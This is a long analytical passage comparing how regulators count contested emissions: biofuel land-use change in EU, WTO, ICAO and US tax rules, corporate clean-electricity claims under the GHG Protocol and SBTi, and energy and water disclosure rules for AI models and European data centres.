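The 55 g figure appeared in official reports but did not affect whether a litre of biodiesel counted towards the target. This was partly an evasion, though a cap has some merit when the estimates are poor, because it limits the damage if the high ones turn out to be right. But this cap treated ethanol and palm biodiesel alike, which ignored the models' clearest finding, that vegetable oils were much worse. It was also set at 7%, which left producers room to grow.

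In *Risk governance in an age of wicked problems*, Palmer analyses the European dispute as a "wicked problem", planning theorists' term for a problem whose definition is itself disputed. The term fits the ILUC case well because some participants were asking how many grams to add to a fuel's score, while others were asking whether Europe should have a biofuel target at all. Better models could help answer only the first question. *ILUC, the 'Science-Policy Interface' and Biofuels Policy in the European Union* examines why the argument over quantifying ILUC became so central to a political conflict.

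### Palm oil as a risk category

The next directive, in 2018, used a category called "high ILUC-risk" instead of a number of grams. It covered crops that were expanding significantly into land that stores a lot of carbon. Fuel from these crops could count towards renewable energy targets only up to each country's 2019 level, and that limit had to fall from the end of 2023, reaching zero by 2030. Companies could still sell the fuel, but there is little reason to buy it if it doesn't count towards the targets.

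A Commission regulation of 2019 supplied the tests, which the European Commission's *The status of production expansion of relevant food and feed crops worldwide* (2026) sets out. A crop is high-risk if it meets both:

1. Its worldwide area has grown since 2008 by more than 1% a year and by more than 100,000 hectares a year.
2. More than 10% of that expansion has gone into high-carbon land, according to the formula below.

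**share = (share into forest + 2.6 × share into wetland and peat) ÷ productivity factor**

The formula multiplies the peat share by 2.6 because drained peat releases more carbon than cleared forest. It then divides by a productivity factor, 2.5 for palm oil and 1 for soybeans, to credit crops that yield more energy per hectare. In the 2019 data, 45% of palm oil's expansion was in forest and 23% was on peat, so its score was (45 + 2.6 × 23) ÷ 2.5, or 42%. Soybeans had 8% in forest and none on peat, so their score was 8%, which was below the threshold for restriction.

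The formula uses inputs that researchers can check on satellite images, which is a real improvement over a model with thousands of parameters. This is possible because the formula addresses an easier question, which is where oil palm spread. The share doesn't measure how much of that spread was due to fuel, and most palm oil goes into food, soap and other products.

It also shifted the argument to particular places. Palmer's *Biofuels and the politics of land-use change* examines how places and ways of talking about the problem interacted in European policy-making. A photograph can show a plantation on drained peat in Borneo but not the indirect effects of European rapeseed, which perhaps made it likely that the first country to face a phase-out would be outside Europe.

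#### The trade rulings

Indonesia and Malaysia, the two largest palm oil producers, brought cases against the EU at the World Trade Organization. The panel reported on Malaysia's case on 5 March 2024 and on Indonesia's in January 2025. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2024), the panel in Malaysia's case accepted the cap and phase-out in principle, but found that faults in their design and implementation amounted to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. Argus Media reports that the panel in Indonesia's case also upheld the limits but faulted the EU for not reviewing its data in time.

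Both sides claimed to have won the WTO case. The Jakarta Post's *RI victory in CPO case at WTO may mean little in practice* (2025) stresses the panel's finding that the EU treated palm fuel less favourably than fuel from European rapeseed and sunflower and from imported soybeans. The European Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) says the panel found broadly for the EU and criticised only its procedures. Parliament is right that the panel did not order the EU to take palm oil off the list. But calling the faults procedural understates them, because out-of-date data and an unworkable exemption scheme can decide which country's crop is listed.

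Neither ruling settled how much land clearing biofuels cause, which was not the panel's job. In Indonesia's case, the EU got 12 months to comply. *Indonesia poised for end to EU's discriminatory palm oil rules* (Kariza, 2026) reports that this period ended on 24 February 2026 with the old rules still in place.

#### The soybean vote

The European Commission responded with a delegated regulation of 10 April 2026, which reduces the limit on high-risk fuels by a seventh of the original amount each year, to zero in 2030. The regulation also replaces the data since 2008 with data since 2014 and, based on the new data, classes soybeans as high-risk, along with palm oil.

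The Commission can adopt a delegated regulation without a full legislative process, but Parliament can veto it. Industry groups asked for a veto. In May, a coalition of trade bodies argued in Euroseeds' *The enactment of high ILUC-risk Delegated Regulation imperils Europe's protein ambitions* (2026) that the soybean listing contradicted Europe's plans to grow more protein. Transport & Environment's *Why soy biofuels must be considered a high deforestation risk* (2026) urged Parliament not to veto the regulation, noting that France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands were already phasing out soy biofuels.

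On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament (2026) rejected the regulation by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions. Another joint industry statement, FEFAC's *European Parliament rejects delegated act on soybean oil* (2026), welcomed the result as a vote for "evidence-based policymaking". Parliament's arguments about evidence vary in quality.

Parliament says that existing law requires data since 2008, and that soybeans would "most likely" stay under 10% on that basis. The legal argument is weak, because the regulation Parliament was voting on would have changed the starting year in the law. Parliament also gives no new calculation to support "most likely", only the 8% figure from 2019. The Commission's reason for starting in 2014 is not much stronger, since it wanted a period long enough to even out yearly fluctuations, and a period starting in 2008 is longer. The best argument for 2014 is that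 it shows what is happening with soybeans now.

Farmers in Brazil often double-crop, growing soybeans and maize on the same field in one year. Parliament says the data don't account for this and so overstate the share of soybean expansion that went into forest. The Commission said in its January report that it used planted areas from Brazil's national statistics because harvested areas count double-cropped land twice. Parliament's resolution doesn't mention this. Overstating total expansion would also lower the share that went into forest, unless the same error attributed too much deforestation to soybeans.

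Crushed soybeans yield about 20% oil, and Parliament argues that demand for the rest, a meal used as animal feed, drives planting. This is a serious point about how to divide responsibility between the two products, but in the same resolution Parliament calls the biofuel market a "key economic driver" of soybean growing in Europe. If fuel demand leads farmers in Romania to plant soybeans, it presumably has some effect in Brazil as well.

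The rest of the resolution mostly concerns money and supply, including losses of about €36 million for EU soybean farmers, €120 million for crushers and up to €1.3 billion for the biodiesel industry.

Neither institution discussed the 10% threshold, although the January report gives a reason to do so. The report raises the estimate of average emissions from expansion into high-carbon land from 19.6 to 25 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year. If 10% was the right limit at the old figure, the limit that allows the same emissions is now 7.8%, which soybeans' old score of 8% would exceed.

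Parliament said it had no objection to phasing out palm oil, whose listing it called "scientifically robust and uncontested", although two governments had contested it for years. But Parliament could only accept or reject the whole act, so its vote also blocked the yearly phase-out steps for palm oil and the corrections meant to satisfy the WTO. The 2018 directive still requires zero by 2030. No revised act seems to have followed by early December 2026. Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year* (2026) reports a warning from Transport & Environment that Indonesia could now retaliate.

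It's still hard to tell how the rules have affected palm oil. EU imports fell just over 5% to about 2.85 million tonnes in the 2025/26 marketing year, which a German oilseed association attributes to legal changes (Biofuels International, *EU palm oil imports declined further*, 2026). But Indonesia's trade ministry says the country's palm oil exports to the EU rose 12.74% in the first four months of 2026 (Shangbao Indonesia, a Chinese-language newspaper, 2026). Both figures include palm oil for food, the second is apparently by value, and a separate EU deforestation law also affects the trade. A fall in European imports would not prove that less forest was cleared, since the oil can go to other buyers.

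### Aviation's formula for two models

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a scheme called CORSIA, under which airlines offset part of the emissions from international flights. Airlines can offset less by using approved alternative fuels, and ICAO needed a land-use value for each fuel. The American and European delegations supported using two models, GTAP-BIO and the European model GLOBIOM, according to Transport & Environment's *Understanding the indirect land use change analysis for Corsia*. A report by the consultancy Cerulogy (2019) notes that GTAP-BIO had until then been used mainly to study American biofuel demand.

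The models often disagreed, so ICAO wrote down what to do when they did. ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Fuels* (2025) gives the rule for new fuels:

- If the two results differ by 8.9 g per MJ or less, use the average.
- If they differ by more, use the lower result plus 4.45 g.

The 8.9 g threshold is a tenth of the 89 g that CORSIA assigns to fossil jet fuel. When the two models' estimates differ by up to that much, the default is their average, so estimates of 10 and 16 g give 13 g. When they differ by more, the default is the lower estimate plus 4.45 g, which is half the threshold. Estimates of 10 and 30 g therefore give 14.45 g instead of the average of 20 g, and raising the higher estimate to 300 g would not change the default.

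This made a large difference for American soybean oil. In the first set of defaults, GTAP-BIO gave 20.0 g and GLOBIOM 50.4 g, so the default value was 24.5 g. All other emissions totaled 40.4 g.

| Land-use value for US soybean jet fuel | Total per MJ | Compared with fossil jet fuel |
|---|---|---|
| GTAP-BIO, 20.0 g | 60.4 g | 32% lower |
| CORSIA's rule, 24.5 g | 64.9 g | 27% lower |
| Average of the two, 35.2 g | 75.6 g | 15% lower |
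| GLOBIOM, 50.4 g | 90.8 g | 2% higher |

CORSIA requires a saving of at least 10%, so the fuel qualifies on every line but the last. The formula is more or less a negotiated compromise between two delegations. Its merits are that it is public and applies to everyone's crop. But there is no scientific reason to think that the lower of two models is nearly right whenever they are far apart. A large gap suggests that at least one of them is badly wrong, and the rule always treats the higher one as the error.

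If only one model produces a result within six months, that result can go forward alone. The values can change. The June 2025 edition adopted newer carbon data and removed a credit for carbon that farming practices were supposed to build up in soil.

### Excluding land use from a tax credit

In 2022 Congress created a tax credit for aviation fuel that emits at least 50% less than fossil jet fuel, measured by CORSIA's method or a similar one. By CORSIA's numbers, soybean fuel emitted only 27% less and did not qualify, and jet fuel from ordinary corn ethanol fell far short. Farm and ethanol groups therefore lobbied the Treasury to accept GREET, which has much lower land-use values. The Clean Air Task Force's *GREET underestimates indirect land use change* (2024) objected that GREET's land-use module was less rigorous and relied on outdated assumptions about which land gets displaced. In April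 2024 the Treasury accepted a modified GREET, with extra credit for certain farming practices.

A broader credit for clean fuels, known as 45Z after its section of the tax code, replaced it in 2025. For a producer that meets certain wage rules, the credit per gallon is

**$1 × (50 − emissions rate) ÷ 50**

with the rate in kilograms of CO2e per million British thermal units (about 1,055 MJ). Every gram of land-use emissions per MJ therefore costs a producer about 2 cents a gallon. GREET's 2020 value of 7.4 g for corn ethanol would cost 16 cents, and California's 19.8 g would cost 42 cents.

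According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the tax law of July 2025 extended the credit to the end of 2029 and ordered the Treasury to exclude ILUC from emissions rates for fuel produced after 31 December 2025. This ended the argument over which value to use. Farm groups had long called the land-use value a penalty, and *45Z Credit Rules Released by Treasury* (Neeley, 2026) also calls it a penalty when describing its removal.

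No new finding prompted the exclusion. It in effect sets land-use emissions at zero, which is outside most published estimates for crop fuels, and Congress did not claim that the figure came from a study. One could defend the exclusion by arguing that a tax credit should depend on what a producer can control, which was Dale's earlier objection to California's standard. The law requires feedstocks to come from the United States, Mexico or Canada, but this doesn't stop food companies from replacing soybean oil diverted to fuel with palm oil.

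The Treasury proposed detailed rules on 4 February 2026. On 8 September the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, published this year's table of emissions rates and said the proposed rules were still under final consideration. Biomass Magazine's *Treasury targets November for release of 45Z regulations* (2026) reported that the Treasury planned to issue the final rules in November, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. The exclusion is in the law itself, so it doesn't depend on these rules.

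The September notice also lets producers claim lower emissions for crops grown with certain regenerative practices. The 45Z credit can therefore reward a farmer in Iowa for looking after the soil without counting any forest cleared abroad to replace the crop. The 2007 law still requires the EPA to count that clearing when it decides whether the same fuel qualifies for the mandate.

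## The dispute over rules for claiming clean electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's market-based method lets companies take credit for clean power they have under contract. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed much stricter conditions for that credit. Most companies that replied opposed them, and the final text is now due at the end of 2028.

### A private standard that laws refer to

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is both a set of accounting standards and the organisation that writes them. It began as a partnership between the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members are companies. Thousands of organisations use its standards, according to GHG Protocol (2026), but it cannot force anyone to report.

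Many governments have built their reporting rules on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. California's 2023 disclosure law requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to follow it when reporting emissions. The EU's reporting standards require both a location-based and a market-based figure for electricity. The international standard IFRS S2 relies on the Protocol's 2004 corporate standard but requires only the location-based figure, plus information about contracts, so new rules for market-based claims would matter less there. A new edition of the Protocol will not necessarily replace the old one in law. KPMG advises companies to keep using the current standards and watch for what regulators say about the next edition.

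The current rules on electricity date from 2015. A company must report the location-based figure and, where electricity contracts are available to it, the market-based figure. Certificates must come from the same market as the consumption and from a period "as close as possible" to it. In practice the period is usually a year, and the market can be as large as the United States.

### Same hour, same grid

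The proposal, which was open for comment from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026, keeps both figures but adds two conditions to the market-based one. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) sets them out:

- **Hourly matching.** A certificate counts only towards electricity the company used in the hour when the plant generated it.
- **Deliverability.** The plant must be somewhere from which its electricity could plausibly reach the company. That normally means the same grid region, though a company could also use prices to show that there was spare transmission capacity from a neighbouring one.

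Companies below a size threshold could keep matching certificates to their electricity use over a month or a year. Companies without hourly meter readings could estimate them from typical patterns of use, and a "legacy clause" would protect contracts signed under the old rules. To prevent double counting, companies would have to use the residual mix for any electricity without a certificate, or a fossil-fuel emission factor if nobody publishes a residual mix for their grid.

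A hypothetical data centre shows how much the two conditions matter. It draws a steady 10 megawatts, or 240 MWh a day, on a grid where unclaimed electricity emits 500 g per kWh. Its owner buys the output of a solar farm that generates 24 megawatts for ten hours a day, which is also 240 MWh. Every day is the same, so generation equals consumption over both a day and a year.

Under the current rules, the owner reports 100% clean electricity and no emissions. With hourly matching, the owner can count only the 10 megawatts that the data centre uses during the ten sunny hours, which comes to 100 MWh a day, or 42% of its electricity. The other 140 MWh add 70 tonnes a day to the owner's reported emissions.

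| What the owner buys | Share matched, current rules | Share matched, proposed rules | Reported emissions per day, proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar farm | 100% | 42% | 70 t |
| Two such solar farms | 100% | 42% | 70 t |
| One solar farm, and a battery that shifts 60 MWh into the night | 100% | 67% | 40 t |
| Half solar, half steady wind | 100% | 71% | 35 t |
| One solar farm in another grid region | 100% | 0% | 120 t |

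The battery row ignores charging losses. If a chatbot prompt in this data centre used 0.24 Wh, its reported emissions would be zero under the current rules and about 0.07 g under the proposed ones, with the same solar farm in both cases.

The second and third rows illustrate the main argument for the change. A second solar farm doesn't improve the owner's hourly figure, but adding a battery does, and a grid with plenty of solar power needs batteries. The second row also illustrates an argument against the change. On a grid that still burns coal at midday, the second solar farm would cut emissions, but the owner would get no credit for the reduction.

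### Who was for and against

The consultation drew 1,072 responses from 56 countries, and 909 of them included a rating of the hourly proposal from 1 to 5. In the table, from GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), ratings of 4 and 5 count as support and ratings of 1 and 2 as opposition.

| Respondents | Number rating hourly matching | Support hourly matching | Oppose it | Support deliverability | Oppose it |
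|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% | 19% | 71% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% | 13% | 71% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% | 29% | 61% |
| Consultants | 81 | 33% | 59% | 48% | 41% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% | 46% | 39% |
| Non-profits | 71 | 49% | 45% | 55% | 36% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% | 80% | 15% |
| All, including types not listed | 909 | 22% | 70% | 30% | 59% |

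Opposition to hourly matching was strongest in eastern Asia (81%) and North America (78%) and weaker in Europe (61%).

The respondents chose to reply, and many had money at stake. Companies would have to pay for the extra certificates and record-keeping, while software firms would sell them the tools. Corporate self-interest doesn't fully explain the result, though, because with companies and industry groups excluded, about 36% of the remaining respondents were in favour and 56% against. Academics and non-profits, who have less to gain or lose, were almost evenly split.

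Among supporters, 96% chose as a reason that hourly matching better reflects how grids work and prevents claims such as "solar at night". Opponents worried most that it would discourage companies from buying clean power at all (87%) and that the paperwork would be an undue burden (86%), while 71% doubted that it would make the accounts meaningfully more accurate. The accuracy objection is weak for a company like the one in the example, whose reported emissions would rise from zero to 70 tonnes a day. The opponents' stronger argument is that nobody can trace electricity through a grid at any hour, so contracts remain a way of sharing out emissions even with hourly matching.

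The relief measures were much more popular. Exemptions from hourly matching had 76% support, and Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reports that about 90% of 801 respondents wanted to protect old contracts. The most commonly suggested exemption threshold was 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year in one grid region. At that level, the data centre in the example, which uses 88 GWh, would have to match by the hour. Some respondents preferred a threshold of 100 to 500 GWh, which would apply the rule only to the largest users, such as the big technology companies. Exempting small users would still leave most of the electricity covered. One respondent cited figures from the disclosure organisation CDP in which 7% of reporting companies buy more than 76% of the electricity.

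Clear majorities of respondents rejected both of the main conditions that would have made the standard more rigorous. Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, still told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard" (Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*), which may be true in general.

### How companies' purchases are supposed to speed up clean power

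Much of the disagreement is about what certificates are for. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a July 2026 meeting, sorts the responses into two theories.

Under the "Three Pillars" theory, a purchase should count only if the power comes from the same hour, the same grid and a new plant. Companies that want to report low emissions must then pay for clean power at the times and places where it is scarce, which gives developers a reason to build storage, geothermal plants and nuclear reactors. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, the rules should make buying as easy as possible, with annual matching and few or no geographical limits, so that more companies take part and more money reaches renewable energy around the world.

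Google is the best-known company on the first side. In 2020 it set a goal of running on carbon-free electricity every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how the company is expanding its use of hourly certificates. In June 2026 the Climate Group, a non-profit that runs the RE100 pledge to buy only renewable electricity, launched a 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition to promote the same approach (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

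Amazon and Meta founded a rival coalition, the Emissions First Partnership, with General Motors, Salesforce and others in 2022. Like the second side, they dislike hourly and local limits, but they want to count the tonnes of CO2 that a purchase prevents. Suppose a company can contract for a solar farm that generates 100,000 MWh a year, either on a grid where each extra kWh of solar power prevents 200 g of CO2 or on one where it prevents 800 g. The farm would prevent 20,000 tonnes a year on the first grid and 80,000 on the second. Under the deliverability rule, the company would get no credit for choosing the second grid if it had no offices or data centres there. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that produces marginal emissions data, told Trellis that counting prevented emissions is a "third option", cheaper and more effective than hourly matching.

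Each company supports the rules that suit its own accounts. About 65% of Google's electricity was already carbon-free in 2025 when measured hour by hour. If Meta had also reached 65% on that measure in 2024, and the rest of its electricity had been counted at the grid average, it would have had to report about 2 million tonnes of emissions from electricity instead of almost none.

#### The modelling on each side

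Supporters of hourly matching cited work from Princeton, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency. In the Princeton simulation, published in *Joule*, hourly matching reduced long-run emissions, but annual matching barely did. "Emissions matching", which resembles what Amazon and Meta want, also had little long-run effect, for the same reason as annual matching. At Berlin, Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown found that matching 90 to 95% of hours cost only slightly more than matching 100% over the year, but that costs rose steeply above 95%.

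Opponents cited WattTime's modelling and a market study by the consultancy Baringa, both of which support investment on the dirtiest grids for the reason given in the solar example. They also cited papers in which WattTime, the research group RMI and the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute warn that the market could shrink if hourly matching becomes compulsory.

The central question is whether the company's contract caused the solar farm to be built. If someone would have built it without the company's money, the 80,000 tonnes in the example are not real savings. The answer probably varies by country. In Texas, a cheap solar farm may well find another buyer for its power, but where banks won't lend without a long contract, the company's commitment could determine whether the farm is built.

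The Princeton work is stronger evidence against annual matching than for the Protocol's proposal, because the proposal left out the third pillar. As some opponents noticed, a company could meet both of the proposal's conditions with certificates from an old hydroelectric dam nearby that runs day and night, without anyone having to build anything.

Both sides also cited evidence from existing markets. Supporters of deliverability reported that Norway sells other European countries certificates for far more electricity than its cables could carry. Opponents reported that certificates available in Bangladesh fell 65% short of consumption. Retailers with hundreds of small sites argued that they can finance a large wind farm only by pooling demand across regions, and that narrow boundaries would lead them to buy cheap unbundled certificates instead. John Powers, formerly of Schneider Electric,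 told Trellis that fewer companies had signed power purchase agreements this year. He blamed uncertainty about the rules, but also higher prices caused by demand from data centres.

### Reporting what a purchase changes

The Protocol ran a separate consultation, over the same dates, on how to estimate the consequences of electricity projects. Its board had decided in July 2025 to leave routine marginal-emissions reporting out of the revised electricity rules and had moved the work to a different project (GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026)). The Protocol's proposed formula multiplies a project's electricity by a marginal emission rate that combines short-run and long-run effects.

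GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) reports 185 responses. Of the 133 people who gave a view on the formula, 63% did not think it appropriate. Many objected to the amount of data it needs. Others called it one-sided, because it counts the emissions that a company's clean-power projects avoid but not those that its own consumption causes. This is the most serious objection for data centres. A company could add a gigawatt of demand, finance a gigawatt of solar panels, and report only the emissions the panels avoid. The experts who first drafted the method had wanted it to give the difference between the emissions caused and the emissions avoided.

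Respondents were also asked how a company should prove that a project would not have happened without its contract. About 64% wanted to require a test that excludes projects already required by law, and 49% a test based on timing, such as whether the contract came before the decision to build. Neither test can show what would have happened without the contract. Estimates of biofuel land use have the same difficulty.

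### Two figures, and a date in 2028

The board responded to the consultation by trying to accommodate both theories. In an informal poll on 14 July 2026, a supermajority of its members favoured developing two market-based figures, each with its own conditions and permitted claims. The members have not decided whether companies would have to report both, could choose between them, or would have to report the first and could add the second.

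The two figures measure different things, so reporting both would be more honest than blending them into one, as the aviation agency ICAO did with the results of its two biofuel models. Whether the figures are required also matters, because if both were optional, the owner of the hypothetical data centre could report the 100% and leave out the 42%.

On 29 July 2026 the GHG Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It now plans to consult on the joint text in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). This schedule replaces the one in BDO's *GHG Protocol consults on Scope 2 and electricity sector consequential accounting*, which gives a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. Companies can therefore go on using annual matching for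 several more years.

### The Science Based Targets rule

Some companies will have to publish an hourly figure under a different private standard, from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets and has approved those of more than 11,000. The standard dates from 11 June 2026 and takes effect on 1 February 2027. In November 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported that the new requirements could force some of Britain's largest businesses to review their electricity tariffs.

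SBTi (2026) requires companies in the stricter of its two categories to calculate their hourly match in every grid region where they use at least 10 GWh a year. But annual matching still counts towards targets, according to SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026). Companies can earn public recognition if their hourly match is at least 50% until 2030, 75% until 2035 and 90% after that. The data centre with one solar farm would miss the 50% threshold. With half solar and half wind, it would meet that threshold but miss the 75% one.

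An earlier draft would have required large electricity users to match a rising share of their consumption with clean electricity by the hour. The NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) calls the omission of this requirement a missed opportunity to increase demand for low-carbon electricity. The disclosure rule is also slow, because companies report the hourly figure only at the end of a target period, which can last years.

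In other respects, SBTi has gone further than the Protocol proposed. It requires deliverability, with exceptions for existing contracts and some new projects, and generally accepts certificates only from plants that started up or had a major refit within the past 15 years. This is a loose version of the third pillar, since a 14-year-old wind farm would qualify, but it excludes the old dam. Companies whose electricity demand is growing fast must also set a target for cutting emissions, measured from the location-based figure, and cannot choose a target for their share of clean power instead. SBTi says this is because of data centres, whose owners could otherwise increase their share of clean power and their emissions at the same time.

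## What AI disclosure rules require, and how they compare with biofuel rules

Most rules on AI's footprint so far require companies to report figures, often confidentially, and few set limits. Agencies, banks and journalists have therefore had to rely on outside estimates, the most repeated of which began as a remark about money.

### How "ten times a Google search" spread

In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in an interview that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The story in The Japan Times (2023) was about computing bills, and Hennessy expected fine-tuning to help lower the cost. In October 2023 de Vries based his 3 Wh estimate on the remark, and his cross-check gave 2.9 Wh.

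In January 2024 the IEA put a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh and a Google search at 0.3 Wh. According to S&P Global, it added that 9 billion searches a day would need almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. (Multiplying the numbers gives 9.5 TWh for the ChatGPT requests. If they replaced the searches, the addition would be 8.5 TWh.)

In May 2024, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) listed the same two numbers among its key messages. Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024) opened with the tenfold comparison and credited the IEA for the numbers. NPR then credited Goldman Sachs in a story that The Public's Radio also ran. The numbers in that story trace back through Goldman Sachs, the IEA and a journal article to a remark about cost by the chairman of a rival company.

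Luccioni and colleagues traced the origin of the 3 Wh figure in their 2025 paper on missing AI data, and read 100 news articles found by searching for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, another 22 gave a different precise figure for a query's energy use, and only 5 called for caution. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) had already called 3 Wh a likely overestimate.

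The IEA has since updated its figures. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, 2026) estimates that doing all conventional internet searches as simple AI queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the agency now quotes Google's 0.24 Wh and Altman's 0.34 Wh per query. Even 4 TWh looks high, since 9 billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh each would use about 1 TWh a year.

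The old figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query probably misled readers more than it misled planners. EPRI's four scenarios for 2030 assume that data centres' electricity use grows by 3.7, 5, 10 or 15% a year, and none of them depends on the energy used per query. No regulator seems to have written the 3 Wh figure into a rule either.

### What companies publish without being made to

Luccioni and colleagues blame such errors on a lack of company data. They checked 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, when it covered 10% of that year's models, then fell as companies stopped describing how they trained their models. In May 2025, models with no usable environmental data processed 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Models whose makers had reported energy or emissions directly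 processed only 2%.

Little had changed by August 2026. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) assessed 39 models for use in German public offices and found no training energy figure for 84.6% of them. The researchers had to estimate energy per query themselves, and their estimates ranged from 0.65 to 40.6 Wh.

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models scored only slightly better on transparency than those that had not, and their lead came from areas such as usage guidance. *MÖVE* (2026), another assessment for the German public sector, reports the same pattern and warns buyers not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation. That is good advice, but the finding doesn't show that the signatories broke the rules, because EU law requires them to record the energy figure but not to publish it.

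### The energy figure in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They must keep technical documentation that includes, under *Annex XI* (2024), the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model." A company that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

The code of practice comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which turns this line of law into boxes to fill in:

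- the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures
- the amount of computation used for training
- the amount of computation used for inference on a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens
- the method behind each number

The form has no box for the energy used in inference. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can see the training figure only if the AI Office asks for it and can give a legal reason. The public and firms that build products on the model don't get it.

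Companies may also enter "N/A" for training energy if their cloud or hardware supplier hasn't given them critical information. A Member of the European Parliament complained that this exempts companies from something the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman announced an inquiry into that answer and asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

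The complaint looks justified, because a company that knows how much computation it used can always make a rough estimate, and even a wide range is far more useful than "N/A". The form's example of a training run is 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the company used H100 chips that each drew 1,050 watts, including the chip's share of the server and building, as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. Training would take about 18,000 MWh if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, and about 35,000 MWh if they ran at 20%.

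#### Training or inference

The annex refers to the energy consumption "of the model", without limiting this to training. The limit came later, when an official quoted by Euronews (2024) in November said that companies would track the energy used in training "as a starting point". A colleague said the Commission would put a measurement method into a delegated act once it had one. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls the neglect of inference a loophole, since inference often makes up much of a system's energy use.

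The choice can reverse a comparison between two models. Developers often train a small model for longer so that it answers as well as a larger one. With invented numbers:

| | Small model, trained for longer | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy, as entered on the form | 20,000 MWh | 10,000 MWh |
| Energy per query | 0.2 Wh | 0.4 Wh |
| Energy for 100 billion queries | 20,000 MWh | 40,000 MWh |
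| Total | 40,000 MWh | 50,000 MWh |

Once each model has answered more than 50 billion queries, the small one uses less energy overall, but an official who saw only the form would think it was twice as bad.

"Training" is ambiguous too. The final runs for Olmo 3 used about 1,950 MWh, while the whole project used about 12,300 MWh. A company could defend either number as its training energy, as long as it described the method.

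The Commission may still widen the boundary. It consulted developers from April to 15 May 2026 for a study of AI energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers both training and inference and will inform the design of a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

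Organisations that use AI can meter only what runs on their own machines. *VERA* (2026), a tool for checking models against the AI Act, records the electricity used by each of its test runs, because a user of an open model may be unable to find out how much was used to train it.

### Labels for European data centres

The EU has separate rules for data centres. A 2024 regulation, summarised by Arthur Cox (2026), requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to send figures to a European database. The European Commission publishes these figures only in aggregate.

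On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme that would give each of these data centres a public label. The European Parliament and national governments then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). If the scheme stands, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft. Each site gets one grade from A to G for PUE and another for on-site water use per kilowatt-hour of computing. A PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, as does water use of 0.10 litres or less. A PUE above 1.90 gets a G, as does water use above 1.00 litre. The label also covers where the energy comes from, whether the site can reuse waste heat, and how flexibly it can use power.

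#### On-site or total water

A data centre with Google's average figures would get an A for energy and a G for water. The table compares it with an invented site that uses dry cooling. That site's C is based on the limits in the March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The figures for power-station water use Berkeley's US factor of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, so European totals would differ.

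| | Google's averages | Dry-cooled site |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.09 (grade A) | 1.30 (grade C) |
| On-site water per kWh of computing | 1.15 L (grade G) | 0.05 L (grade A) |
| Power-station water per kWh of computing | 4.9 L | 5.9 L |
| Total water | 6.1 L | 5.9 L |

(The label counts fresh water taken in, not water consumed. That would raise Google's on-site figure to about 1.4 litres and leave the grade at G.)

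The two sites use almost the same amount of water in total but get opposite grades. The grades are still useful to a town worried about its own supply but would mislead an investor who wanted to know which site uses less water overall.

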